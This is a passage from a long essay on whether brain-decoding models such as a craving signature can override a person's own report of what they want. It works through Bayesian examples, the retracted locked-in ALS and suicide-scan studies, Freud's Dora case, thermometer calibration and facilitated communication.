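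(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how common the want is in the first place:

| People who want it | Chance of the want if the pattern is present | Chance of the want if the pattern is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% |

A sincere report changes the starting point. If only 5 per cent of people who sincerely deny a want actually have it, then finding the pattern in one of them raises the chance to just 14 per cent. Her denial would still be much more likely to be right than wrong. This assumes that the pattern is as common among deniers as among other people, both for those who have the want and for those who don't, which researchers would have to check. In this example, making the pattern rarer in people without the want would help more than making it more common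 in people with it. If it appeared in 3 per cent of people without the want instead of 30, the 43 per cent would rise to 88.

Craving for company may also produce the craving signature. Defendini, Tomova and Koban (2026), in *The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving*, applied the signature to scans of 30 people who had gone ten hours without food, ten hours without any contact with others, or neither. Its scores predicted how much they craved both food and company. The scores for pictures of food were higher after fasting than on an ordinary day, and the scores for pictures of people together were higher after isolation.

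Defendini and colleagues see this as evidence that the brain handles these cravings in similar ways. It also makes it harder to tell from a score which thing someone wants. If the smoker gets a high score while looking at a photograph of friends smoking outside a pub, she may be craving the cigarette or the company. The scores did not predict how much people liked pictures of flowers, which fits the evidence that wanting and liking are separate. But the researchers asked how much people craved the food and the company and how much they liked the flowers, so the wording of the questions could partly explain the difference.

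According to Chandler, some researchers hope to reduce the problem by collecting data on many more mental states to learn which ones share a pattern. Others give the decoder an easier task, such as identifying which of several known objects a person is looking at, and this approach has worked better so far. For wants, it would mean using the decoder to tell which of two snacks a hungry person prefers, rather than whether she wants anything at all.

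### From a group to one person

A decoder that works well on average across volunteers may not work for the person in the scanner. Chandler calls this the group-to-individual problem. That person may differ from the volunteers in age or in some way nobody has measured, or may just be unusual.

Groups with different average brain responses can still overlap a great deal. *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse* compares patients addicted to stimulants with people who were not. In three brain regions, the patients responded more strongly to pictures of drugs. The largest difference, in a part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine, was 0.92 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. If the responses in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen patient would respond more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the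 other group only 74 per cent of the time, and nearly one patient in five would respond less strongly than the other group's average. For the nucleus accumbens, where the difference was smallest, the first figure is 65 per cent.

A decoder may also distinguish between people without tracking changes within any of them. *Decoding Craving* (2023), a commentary by Konova and Schweitzer, describes an example from work by Kathleen Garrison and colleagues. Garrison's group scanned 274 adolescents and adults while recorded scripts led them to crave something, feel stressed or relax. Their decoder, which used the connections between brain regions, predicted each person's average craving with a correlation of about 0.4, accounting for roughly 16 per cent of the differences between people. It did about as well using scans taken while people were relaxing. But the researchers could not predict how much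 a person's craving changed during the experiment.

Such a decoder might identify the smoker as someone who tends to have strong cravings, but its output could not show that she is wrong when she says she has no craving now. Konova and Schweitzer accept that this may limit its use for tracking one person over time, though they think it could help predict later craving.

Researchers can avoid the group-to-individual problem by fitting a decoder to one person and using it only on her. Chandler notes that such decoders are easier to make accurate. But the smoker would have to spend many hours in a scanner rating her cravings, and the decoder would then depend entirely on her reports. If she regularly overlooks a craving while concentrating on something else, her ratings will label the recordings from those moments "no craving", and the decoder will learn to give similar brain activity the same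 label.

Harp, Wager and Kober (2024) list what researchers should show before they treat a brain pattern as a marker of addiction: that it responds to the state in question and not to others, that it makes predictions, and that it works on new data. The craving signature has some initial evidence for all three. It does not yet meet the much stricter standard needed to overrule one person's report on one occasion.

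### Forecasts that beat self-report

The most striking results for brain data come from studies that predict behaviour. In 2010 Emily Falk and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people while showing them messages about the benefits of sunscreen. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, predicted how much their sunscreen use changed over the following week. It accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation beyond what their stated attitudes and intentions explained. The improvement is large, but the group was small and the study relied on participants' own reports of their sunscreen use.

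Two years later, Falk's group showed about 30 smokers who hoped to quit advertisements from three television campaigns for a helpline, and scanned their brains as they watched. The smokers rated the most successful campaign lowest, but activity in the same brain area ranked all three in the order of how much they increased calls to the helpline. A random ranking of three campaigns would be right one time in six.

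Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson found something similar with crowdfunding in 2017. They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to give money to projects on a real website. Neither the participants' decisions nor their ratings predicted which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later, but activity in the nucleus accumbens did. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study.

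In both the helpline and crowdfunding studies, brain scans predicted the behaviour of other people, so the studies are poor evidence about what the people in the scanner wanted. In the crowdfunding study, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict each participant's own decisions but not the projects' success. The signal that best predicted the projects' success may have worked because it left out considerations peculiar to each participant, which an observer needs in order to know what one person wants.

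*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), by Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel, reports a test of whether brain activity recorded when people aren't choosing can predict their choices, which would be useful where nobody can observe a choice. The researchers scanned people who were only looking at pictures of snacks, and later had them choose between the snacks. Using the scans, they predicted choices between new snacks, and choices by new people, better than chance. They did not show that this works better than asking people which snack they would like.

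Brain data have therefore added most to self-report in small groups, when the outcome was later behaviour. Only the sunscreen study found clearly better predictions for the people who were scanned. Someone whose sunscreen use went up may have wanted to protect her skin more than she had realised, or a persuasive message may have changed her habits without her thinking much about it.

### The example of pain

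Pain researchers have a better brain signature than craving researchers do, and they still advise against using it to overrule patients. Tor Wager and colleagues tested the pain signature on 114 people across four studies in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013). It distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90 per cent of the time, and the response weakened when people received a powerful painkiller. Because the researchers controlled the temperature, they could check the signature against that as well as people's ratings. Craving researchers have no equivalent to temperature, though making people fast comes close.

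In 2017 a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain, led by Karen Davis, advised doctors and courts not to use brain scans to support or dispute a person's claim to have chronic pain, and to treat imaging as a way of studying how pain works. Chronic pain often has no measurable outside cause, and a brain signature that responds to a hot plate on a healthy volunteer's arm may not respond to chronic pain, so a low score would not rule out pain. This reasoning applies even more strongly to craving, because the signature for craving is less accurate.

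Chandler is more open to brain data. She points out that the usual ways of judging other people's minds are also bad, and that doctors and courts are more likely to dismiss some people's pain than others'. A patient whom nobody believes might reasonably ask for a scan. Chandler would judge a brain-based method by whether it improves on existing methods at a reasonable cost. Even an accurate method could do harm if people came to doubt their own experience whenever the results contradicted it.

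### Implants that detect an intention early

Electrodes in the brain record neurons' activity much more directly than a scanner can, and researchers usually fit the decoder to one user. Richard Andersen, who leads a trial of implants at the California Institute of Technology, told *Nature* in 2025 about a paralysed woman who played a virtual piano by imagining herself pressing the keys. He said the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play.

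This is a clear example of a decoder detecting an intention before the person could report it, but its output did not contradict her. She had agreed to play the piano, and the researchers had fitted the decoder to movements they had asked her to imagine. The intention was also for an action less than a second away. If an implant detected that the smoker was about to reach for a packet, and she then pulled her hand back, the decoder would have been right about the movement, but we would not have learned whether she wanted to give up smoking.

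Implants can also pick up thoughts that the user does not want to act on. Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) that they could decode sentences which people with severe paralysis only imagined saying. They could sometimes also detect numbers that participants were silently counting during another task. Such a device might speak aloud a thought that its user meant to keep private. The researchers therefore tested a version that let the user signal when she wanted to be heard, by starting to decode only after she thought of a password. It recognised the password more than 98 per cent of the time.

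### What a complete scan would leave open

Armstrong argued in a 2020 post on LessWrong that even if researchers solved these technical problems and could record everything in the smoker's brain, they would still not know what she wanted. They would have the whole mechanism, but no labels showing which parts were preferences, beliefs or biases.

A complete recording might show that one process pushes the smoker towards a cigarette whenever she sees a packet, and that another holds her back when she thinks about her health. Two researchers could agree about every neuron and still disagree about whether she wants to smoke but is held back by fear, or wants to stop but is hindered by a faulty reward system. Some labels would be fairly easy to defend. If part of the mechanism changes when she learns that the shop has closed, that part probably has something to do with what she believes. But calling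 either process a bias presupposes an answer to the researchers' dispute, because it implies that the process interferes with what she really wants.

The recording could still settle whether she is drawn to cigarettes. With Schroeder's reward-learning theory of desire, the researchers could also infer whether she wants them, but the recording would not show that his theory was correct.

Economists have had a similar argument about welfare, meaning how well off a person is. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that brain data cannot confirm or refute economic models, because those models describe only choices. Economists normally judge people to be better off when they get what they would choose. On this view, a neuroscientist who concludes from someone's brain activity that a choice made her worse off is using a different definition of welfare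 and has not shown the economists' definition to be wrong. Gul and Pesendorfer could still recognise that the smoker struggles with temptation. In their earlier theory, people reveal this struggle by choosing to have fewer options, as she does when she asks a friend to hide her cigarettes.

Bernheim also starts from choices, but he thinks that brain data could show which of them to disregard. He and Rangel gave the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Because the visitors misunderstood their situation, their choice does not show that they wanted to be hit, and it is no guide to their welfare. In less obvious cases, evidence about attention, memory or learning might show that someone had made a similar mistake.

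Bernheim's approach seems better for judging conflicts about wants, because an observer who must accept every choice cannot distinguish a want from a mistake. In earlier work on addiction, he and Rangel suggested that drug cues can push people into taking a drug regardless of their preferences. If brain data showed that this happens to the smoker when she passes the tobacconist, we would have reason to discount her purchases, and so to believe her when she says she wants to stop.

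But brain data alone can't support that conclusion. In a theoretical paper, *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025) argues that activity in the brain's reward regions reflects how someone values a thing in a particular setting, and that anyone who draws conclusions about that person's welfare from it has to add and defend a standard of their own. In the smoker's case, the standard would be that a purchase is not evidence of what she wants if a cue triggered it regardless of her aims. Most people would probably accept that standard for a cigarette, but they might be less willing to accept it for an ice cream she bought on impulse after seeing a poster, even if her brain activity was much the same.

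## Telling a better model from a faulty one

Suppose the smoker tells a clinic that she has no craving for cigarettes, but a decoder gives her a high craving score. She may have overlooked a craving that the decoder detected, or the decoder may be faulty. The score would be the same either way, so someone has to check the possible causes of the disagreement.

### Why a report and a model disagree

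| Cause | What it would mean for the smoker | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different senses of "want" | She denies a felt urge, and the decoder responds to pull | Write out both claims in full and see whether both could be true |
| A changed mind | She craved a cigarette in the scanner but not an hour later | Compare the times, then repeat the question and the scan together |
| An insincere report | She is telling the clinic what she thinks it wants to hear | Ask again in private, when nothing depends on the answer |
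| A mistaken report | She missed the craving because the technician kept talking | Ask again without the distraction |
| An analysis error | Someone mislabelled the recordings or used the wrong statistical test | Have someone else redo the analysis, and run it on shuffled data |
| A misspecified model | The decoder treats any strong response to a picture of cigarettes as craving, but the picture disgusts her | Find a situation in which the assumption makes a prediction that could fail |
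| A group pattern that does not fit her | Her brain responds differently from the volunteers' brains | Test the decoder on her when nobody doubts what she wants |

It takes almost no effort to check whether the person's report and the observer's evidence concern the same claim and the same time, so it makes sense to do that first. In the diet study by Wiers and colleagues, for example, the ratings and the brain scores came from different times and different comparisons, so nobody could say which were wrong without first accounting for those differences.

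A calculation error and a false assumption in a model need different checks. A second analyst can find a calculation error by reworking the same data, but will get the same wrong answer if the calculations are correct and the assumption is false. X's engineers could have kept recalculating their engagement scores without learning that people often reply to posts they dislike. To find that out, the engineers would have had to ask users whether they wanted more posts like the ones they had replied to.

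A decoder can also pass every test on volunteers and still fail on the smoker. To check, the clinic could scan her after a night without cigarettes, when she says she is desperate for one, and again just after she has smoked. If her score is the same both times, a high score on another day is no reason to doubt her.

### How much one disagreement shows

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question about what they want correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a sound decoder is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true and that the errors are independent, so the decoder is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. With only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The person is right and the decoder wrong in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 per cent of cases, and the decoder is right and the person wrong in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9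 per cent. The person is therefore right in 1.9 / (1.9 + 4.9), or 28 per cent, of disagreements.

This calculation assumes that the decoder works. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance it is broken and answers at random. This is like testing 100,000 people, each with a different decoder, when 5,000 of the decoders are broken.

| | Person right, decoder wrong | Person wrong, decoder right | All disagreements |
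|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 sound decoders | 1,805 | 4,655 | 6,460 |
| 5,000 broken decoders | 2,375 | 125 | 2,500 |
| Total | 4,180 | 4,780 | 8,960 |

Broken decoders produce 2,500 of the 8,960 disagreements, so a disagreement raises the chance of a fault from 5 per cent to 28 per cent. (The match with the earlier 28 per cent is a coincidence.) The person is right in 4,180 of the disagreements, or 47 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance of a fault nearly removes the decoder's advantage, because a sound decoder rarely contradicts people and a broken one does so half the time. If the initial chance of a fault were above 6.25 per cent, the person would be more likely than the decoder to be right when they disagreed.

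Other people's results can help show whether the decoder is faulty. If its result also conflicted with the next person's report, the chance that it was broken would rise to 74 per cent. If its results had matched the reports of nine people before the smoker, we could almost rule out that its output was random. But it could still work for most people and fail for her.

A decoder's errors are often not independent of the person's, since a decoder trained on people's reports may learn their mistakes. Suppose that half of a sound decoder's errors occur when the person is also wrong. The two then agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both are wrong in about one agreement in 95 instead of one in 930. When they disagree, the person is right only 20 per cent of the time if the decoder is certain to be sound. With the 5 per cent chance of a fault, she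 is right 46 per cent of the time, almost the same as before.

More seriously, shared errors make it hard to know how accurate the decoder is. If people's reports are right 95 per cent of the time, a decoder that reproduced every report exactly would also be right 95 per cent of the time, but it would score 100 per cent when tested against those reports. Anyone who looks for faults only when the decoder contradicts someone will miss these errors.

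Two models can share errors too. If a second reliable decoder also contradicted the smoker, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance that she was right would fall from 28 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If the second decoder made exactly the same errors as the first, perhaps because researchers had trained both on the same recordings, the chance would stay at 28 per cent.

### The patients who were said to love life

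A fault matters even more when the person can't contradict the model. Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, claimed to have read "yes" and "no" answers from the brains of four people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Two were completely locked in, meaning they could no longer move even their eyes. The other two were close to that state and had no reliable way to communicate.

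The patients wore caps that shone near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. They heard recorded statements with known answers, such as "You were born in Berlin", and had 15 seconds after each to think "ja" or "nein". Chaudhary and colleagues trained a computer to tell the two responses apart and reported that it was right more than 70 per cent of the time.

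The researchers then asked three of the patients questions that only the patients could answer. MIT Technology Review's *Reached Via a Mind-Reading Device* reports that all three answered "yes" to "I love to live" and "Are you happy?" The researchers did not ask the fourth patient, a woman in her early twenties, because the decoder worked less well for her and because they and her parents were worried about her emotional state. One family wanted to know whether a patient would agree to his daughter marrying her boyfriend, Mario. Big Think quotes the Wyss Center, one of the institutes behind the research, as reporting that the patient answered "no" nine times out of ten.

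Niels Birbaumer, the senior neuroscientist on the project, told PLOS, the paper's publisher, that he hoped more patients would "decide for life" when they could no longer breathe unaided. But in the paper itself, Chaudhary and colleagues advised caution about the answers on quality of life and asked other researchers to repeat the work.

The researchers' checks on those answers were weak. They considered an answer reliable enough if a patient gave it seven times out of ten and the questioning continued over a long period. But a coin tossed ten times lands on the same side at least seven times in about a third of attempts. They also compared the answers to "I love to live" and "I rarely feel sad". A contented patient would say "yes" to both, but so would a decoder that tended to produce "yes" whatever the patient was thinking. Nor did the answers seem implausible enough to suggest a fault,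 since earlier surveys had found that many people with ALS feel positive about their lives.

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist then at the University of Tübingen, where much of the research took place, reanalysed the published data. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he reports that a decoder built on these data was right 49.4 per cent of the time on average, about what guessing would achieve, and did not do significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

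Chaudhary and colleagues had also used a t test, which compares the difference between two averages with how much the measurements vary. They had first averaged over all the statements and sessions, so the only variation left was between the 20 channels that measured different parts of the brain. The channels recorded very similar signals, which made even a trivial difference look significant. Similarly, if someone hung 20 thermometers in a room on a warm Monday and a cool Tuesday, all 20 would read higher on Monday by about the same amount, but that would not be evidence that Mondays are generally warmer than Tuesdays.

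Spüler showed this by shuffling the statements at random, so that the "yes" and "no" groups were unrelated to the right answers. A sound test should then find a difference only occasionally, by chance, but the original test found a significant difference in all ten shufflings. When he averaged over the channels first and kept the variation between sessions, the difference between "yes" and "no" disappeared for every patient.

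In his reanalysis, he could not explain how the decoder had scored above 70 per cent while the patients were using it, and the paper did not describe the decoder in enough detail for him to copy it exactly. The paper's averages for those sessions included only the days on which the decoder had beaten a threshold for chance, which makes any decoder look better. But it had beaten the threshold on ten of the 14 days, too many for guessing to explain.

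The University of Tübingen found scientific misconduct by Birbaumer and Chaudhary in June 2019, and Germany's main research funder, the DFG, did the same in September. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the two had not filmed the patients' sessions in full, though their paper claimed they had, and had left out a lot of data without making this clear enough. The DFG banned Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. It did not rule on whether the method worked, but Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in "Brain Reading" Research* reports that an expert commissioned by the DFG confirmed Spüler's findings. Birbaumer said that filming had often stopped because patients needed care, and he stood by his results.

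The journal's editors withdrew the paper in December 2019. According to their notice, *Retraction* (2019), the authors refused to sign it. Birbaumer sued the funder, the DFG, and they settled in 2022. The DFG (2022) explained that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023 and that both sides agreed it had followed its own rules. The court made no final decision on the misconduct, and each side kept its opinion. The DFG rejected claims that the settlement had rehabilitated him.

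None of this shows that the patients did not want to live, or that nobody could ever ask them. In 2022 Birbaumer's team reported in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that a man with electrodes implanted in his brain had learned to spell out his needs by choosing letters. A faulty decoder would be much easier to notice with spelling than with yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of those questions right but is very unlikely to produce a sensible sentence.

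### The scan for suicidal thoughts

In another well-known case, the researchers' method gave their model information about the people it was supposed to be tested on. Marcel Just and colleagues claimed in a 2017 study that they could use brain activity to identify people who had thought about suicide. They scanned 79 young adults as they thought about words such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". They excluded many because the scans were noisy, and based their main result on 17 people who had thought about suicide and 17 who had not reported such thoughts.

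The researchers trained the model on 33 of the 34 people, had it classify the remaining one, and repeated this for each person. The model correctly classified 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 others, or 91 per cent overall.

This is a reasonable way to test a model if the person left out has no influence on how the researchers build it. But the final model used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, argue that Just and colleagues must have picked these by looking for the combination that gave the best results across all 34 people, including the person left out of each test. There are 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30, and with so few people, some combination is likely to separate the two groups by luck.

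Verstynen and Kording reran the model without this selection:

| Words and regions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The six chosen words and five chosen regions | 91% |
| The six chosen words, all regions | 65% |
| All 30 words, the chosen regions | 59% |
| All words and all regions | 41% |

The last figure means that the model classified 14 of the 34 people correctly, slightly fewer than the 17 expected by chance. Verstynen and Kording also tried to repeat the original search for the best words and regions. This produced a single word, "vitality", which was not one of the six, and an accuracy of 32 per cent.

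They did not have the exact code Just and colleagues had used for the selection, so they had to infer part of the method. But Just and colleagues found the flaw themselves while preparing a reply, and retracted the paper in April 2023. In their notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), they accepted that they had tuned the model to that particular set of people. Just maintained that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable", and said the group was preparing a corrected analysis.

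According to Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), a reviewer asked for a test on new people, and the editor rejected the paper in July 2017 because it lacked one. The journal published it that October anyway, after the researchers added an analysis of 21 of the people they had excluded. They reported 87 per cent accuracy and called the analysis a replication. The reviewer had already seen it, found irregularities in it and still wanted a new sample. By then, or soon after, the result had helped Just and a co-author win a $3.8 million grant for a larger study.

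Even if the 91 per cent had been genuine, it would not have shown that the model could find suicidal thoughts that people denied. Because the researchers had grouped participants by self-report, they could not tell a hidden thought from a false alarm. The studies behind the craving signature had the same limitation.

Verstynen told Retraction Watch that many studies from the same period probably have similar problems. If so, 5 per cent is too low an estimate of the chance that a newly published decoder is faulty when nobody else has tested it. If the chance is even slightly higher, the person's own report is more likely to be right than the decoder. Blind tests, in which the people running the model do not know the right answers, can prevent many of these errors.

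### Dora's denials

A model can also be faulty because its defenders treat every response as support for it. The best-known example is Sigmund Freud's treatment of an 18-year-old he called Dora, which was partly a dispute about what she wanted. Two years earlier, Dora had told her mother that a family friend, Herr K., had made advances to her. Herr K. denied it, and her father believed him. Freud believed Dora's account, but he concluded that she was in love with Herr K. and had repressed it, though she said she was not.

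In his 1905 case history, Freud treated his patient Dora's "no" to such an idea as a sign of how strongly she was repressing it. Marcus (1974) quotes his account of their last session, on 31 December 1900, in which Dora listened "without any of her usual contradictions". Freud thought she seemed moved, but she wished him a happy new year and the treatment ended.

Dora may have been attracted to Herr K. without realising it, just as the smoker may be drawn to cigarettes without feeling it. But an observer can count a denial as evidence for his view only if he would count an admission as evidence against it. Suppose that before asking Dora, Freud thought there was an even chance that she loved Herr K. If "no" would raise that chance to 60 per cent, "yes" would have to lower it below 50. Otherwise her answer could only raise his confidence or leave it unchanged, so he would have reason to be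 more confident before he asked.

Freud knew about this objection. Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, describes a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. He replied that he did not take either answer at face value. When an analyst suggests an account of something the patient has forgotten, which Freud called a construction, the analyst should look at what happens next:

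| The patient's response | How Freud interprets it |
|---|---|
| "Yes", and nothing more | No evidence; the patient may be agreeing in order to hide something else |
| "Yes", followed by new memories that fit | Support |
| "No" | Occasionally a justified objection; usually resistance, or a sign that the construction is incomplete |
| "I've never thought of that" | Support |
| A related thought or a slip of the tongue | Support |
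| Worse symptoms, in patients who resist getting better | Support |
| No reaction at all | The construction is probably wrong, unless the reaction comes later |

This is a better position than the one Freud took with Dora, because he now says that a "no" is not evidence that the analyst is right. He also accepts that a patient's failure to react to a construction counts against it. But he sets no time limit, so an analyst can always go on waiting. He compares the analyst to a servant in a play who answers every objection with "All will become clear in the course of future developments." He also doesn't consider that a patient might get worse because the suggestion was false and upsetting.

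Some analysts still defend reading denials as admissions. One, writing in Philosophy World Democracy, calls the practice "an almost infallible interpretive tool", though he acknowledges that many of his colleagues object. To know how often it fails, he would need a way to find out what a patient meant without relying on his own interpretation.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made the most detailed criticism of Freud's evidence in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He argued that what patients say during treatment is suspect, largely because the analyst may have suggested it to them. Freud thought people greatly exaggerated this danger and said it had never happened in his own practice. Freud's assurance is hard to accept after the choice blindness experiments, in which a brief exchange with a stranger led people to defend choices they had never made.

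Grünbaum's criticism also applies to the indirect signs in Freud's table. New memories, related thoughts and slips of the tongue all come from a patient who has just heard the analyst's theory, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Grünbaum called their agreement a "pseudo-convergence". They can all be misleading for the same reason, like the outputs of several decoders trained on the same recordings.

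Freud sometimes offered a patient's recovery as an outside check on the analyst's account of them, arguing that patients get better only if the account is true. Grünbaum replied that this was unproven, since people may recover for other reasons. Freud could not have used the argument for Dora, because she left before the treatment was finished.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum also used Nisbett and Wilson's experiments to argue that patients can't confirm an interpretation by looking inwards. If he is right, Dora's agreement would have been poor evidence that a repressed love had caused her symptoms. The experiments give less reason to dismiss her denial, because they tested whether people know why they do things, whereas her denial was also about what she felt.

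The philosopher Karl Popper objected more broadly that no human behaviour could contradict Freud's theory, so it was not scientific. Grünbaum (2009), in *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis*, replies that Popper could not imagine any such behaviour and wrongly concluded that there was none. Grünbaum thinks the theory can be tested, but that Freud's evidence does not support it. Even if some study could have refuted the general theory, Freud treated Dora's answers in a way that meant nothing she said to him could have refuted his claim about her.

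### Deciding in advance what would count against the model

Anyone who sets a model against a person's word should therefore say beforehand what result would show the model is wrong. As noted earlier, an observer who wants to correct the smoker must also explain how she made her mistake. Freud's explanation was repression, but he could apply it to any denial, so it did not help him tell a false denial from a true one. If the technician thinks his questions made the smoker miss her craving, he can let her sit in silence before asking again. If she still reports no craving, he has to give up that explanation.

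The commitment has to cover the method as well as the result. Just and colleagues had a clear standard of success, but they chose the words and regions after seeing which ones met it. Chaudhary and colleagues seemed to have a test that could fail, until Spüler showed that it gave a positive result with shuffled data. Running the whole analysis on shuffled data before looking at the real answers is an easy way to find out whether a test can fail.

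For the smoker, the technician might write down that a score above a fixed level means a craving, and predict that someone with such a score will accept a cigarette if offered one within the next hour. He would also have to record how often people with low scores accept, because the prediction doesn't test the score if nearly everyone does. If she refuses, he can't say that she is resisting her craving unless he listed that possibility beforehand and named another sign of it, such as looking at the packet more often than people with low scores do. If she accepts, she may still have felt no craving during the scan, and it would be fair to ask her about that before deciding that she was wrong.

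## Testing a model before it outranks the person's report

A technician who distrusts both what the smoker says and what she does seems to have nothing left to check his scanner against. A participant in the 2011 LessWrong discussion faced this problem while imagining an experiment in which people would live in surroundings designed from their brain scans. If people's words were unreliable, questionnaires couldn't show whether the experiment had worked. If their actions were unreliable too, their choice to stay would be little evidence of success. More scans wouldn't help, because the usefulness of scans was what the experiment was testing. The participant could think of only a crude measure, which was to count a rise in depression or suicide as failure.

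Someone replied that actions are the best evidence of what people want and asked why anyone should distrust them. The participant pointed to the hours people spend on things they don't much like and that don't help them reach their goals. That is a reason to distrust some actions, but the problem arises only if we distrust all of them. If some statements or actions are reliable in some conditions, researchers can check an instrument in those conditions before relying on it elsewhere.

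### How thermometers came to correct the skin

The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows that this can work. People first accepted thermometers because the readings rose and fell roughly as things felt warmer and cooler. Later they let thermometers overrule what they felt. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading. People had reason to trust that reading because thermometers had already agreed with the skin in clear cases, gave the same reading in the same conditions, and picked up differences too small to feel.

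Mercury and alcohol thermometers both matched what people felt but disagreed with each other at many temperatures, so people's sensations were not enough to choose between them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities. He preferred air because mercury thermometers had failed a test that any accurate type would have to pass, although passing it did not prove that air thermometers were right.

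Researchers could come to trust a craving decoder in a similar way. Its scores would have to match smokers' reports when nobody doubts what they want, stay the same when nothing has changed, and fit other kinds of evidence, such as how hard a smoker will work for a cigarette. Agreement with a second decoder would be weak evidence of accuracy if researchers had trained both on the same ratings.

The thermometer corrected people's beliefs about the temperature of water, but it didn't disprove that lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water. In the same way, a decoder that passed every test might correct what the smoker believes about the pull of cigarettes without disproving her report of how she feels.

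### Finding reports good enough to test against

Researchers first need to know when people's reports about themselves are accurate. The philosopher Maja Spener suggested in *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) that they could look at everyday abilities that work only if people judge their own experience correctly. For example, an optician asks which of two lenses looks sharper, and the resulting glasses usually work. Similarly, if the smoker takes nicotine gum whenever she notices a craving, and this helps her get through the day without smoking, she is probably good at noticing strong cravings. She may still miss weak ones while someone is talking to her. Matthias Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2021) defends calibration against sceptics who say that researchers can't check a method of detecting experience unless they already have one that works.

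Psychologists who study how well people read each other's minds face a similar problem. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, point out that most tests ask about characters in stories or films, who have no real mental states to check the answers against. They instead filmed mock job interviews and asked the interviewers and candidates to report in private what they were thinking. Fifty-five other people then watched the recordings and guessed what the interviewers and candidates had reported. This is a sensible way to compare observers, but it treats the private reports as the truth, so an observer who knew a candidate's mind better than the candidate did would have lost marks for it.

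*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) considers theories that predict a person's experience from internal data, such as a brain scan. Researchers test such a theory by comparing its prediction with the experience they infer from the person's report. If the two don't match, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

Suppose the internal data can change while the report stays the same. Then two people could both say "no craving" although their scans lead the theory to predict a craving in one and none in the other. Because both gave the same report, the researchers infer the same experience for both, so the theory must conflict with at least one of the reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data and reports are fully independent, such a pair is possible for every report anyone could give. In that case, either the theory is false or none of the inferences from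 reports is correct.

Suppose the report r completely determines the internal data i that the theory uses, so that i = f(r). The prediction can then never conflict with the report, whatever the person's brain is like, so no experiment could count against the theory. A decoder that only repeated what smokers said would have this defect.

The proof is about conscious experience, so it applies more to felt urges than to dispositions, which researchers can also test by offering someone a cigarette. Its first half is less worrying for a clinic than it sounds, because many of Kleiner and Hoel's pairs consist of very different systems, such as a brain and a computer that gives the same answers. A clinic claims only that its decoder works on human smokers. Kleiner and Hoel reply that scans and reports could probably fail to match within human brains too, especially if researchers stimulate them.

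To avoid this problem, Kleiner and Hoel suggest a "lenient dependency", in which reports constrain the predictions without fixing them, though they know of no current theory or test that achieves this. Researchers might come close by fitting a decoder to reports made in good conditions, such as a quiet room and an obvious craving, and allowing its predictions to differ from reports made in worse ones. They would need evidence that the decoder still works in the worse conditions, where they can't use the reports to check it.

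### Facilitated communication

People have sometimes accepted an instrument without any such evidence. In 1977 Rosemary Crossley, who worked at a hospital in Melbourne, began developing facilitated communication for people with severe disabilities who could not speak. A helper, called a facilitator, steadied the person's hand or arm while the person picked out letters on a board or keyboard. Lilienfeld, Marshall and colleagues (2014) write in *The persistence of fad interventions in the face of negative scientific evidence* that supporters came to believe most non-speaking people with autism had roughly normal intelligence, but a fault in the connection between language and movement stopped them from showing it. Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, reported in 1990 that 21 people who had been unable to communicate were now typing fluent messages. Thousands of people trained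 as facilitators.

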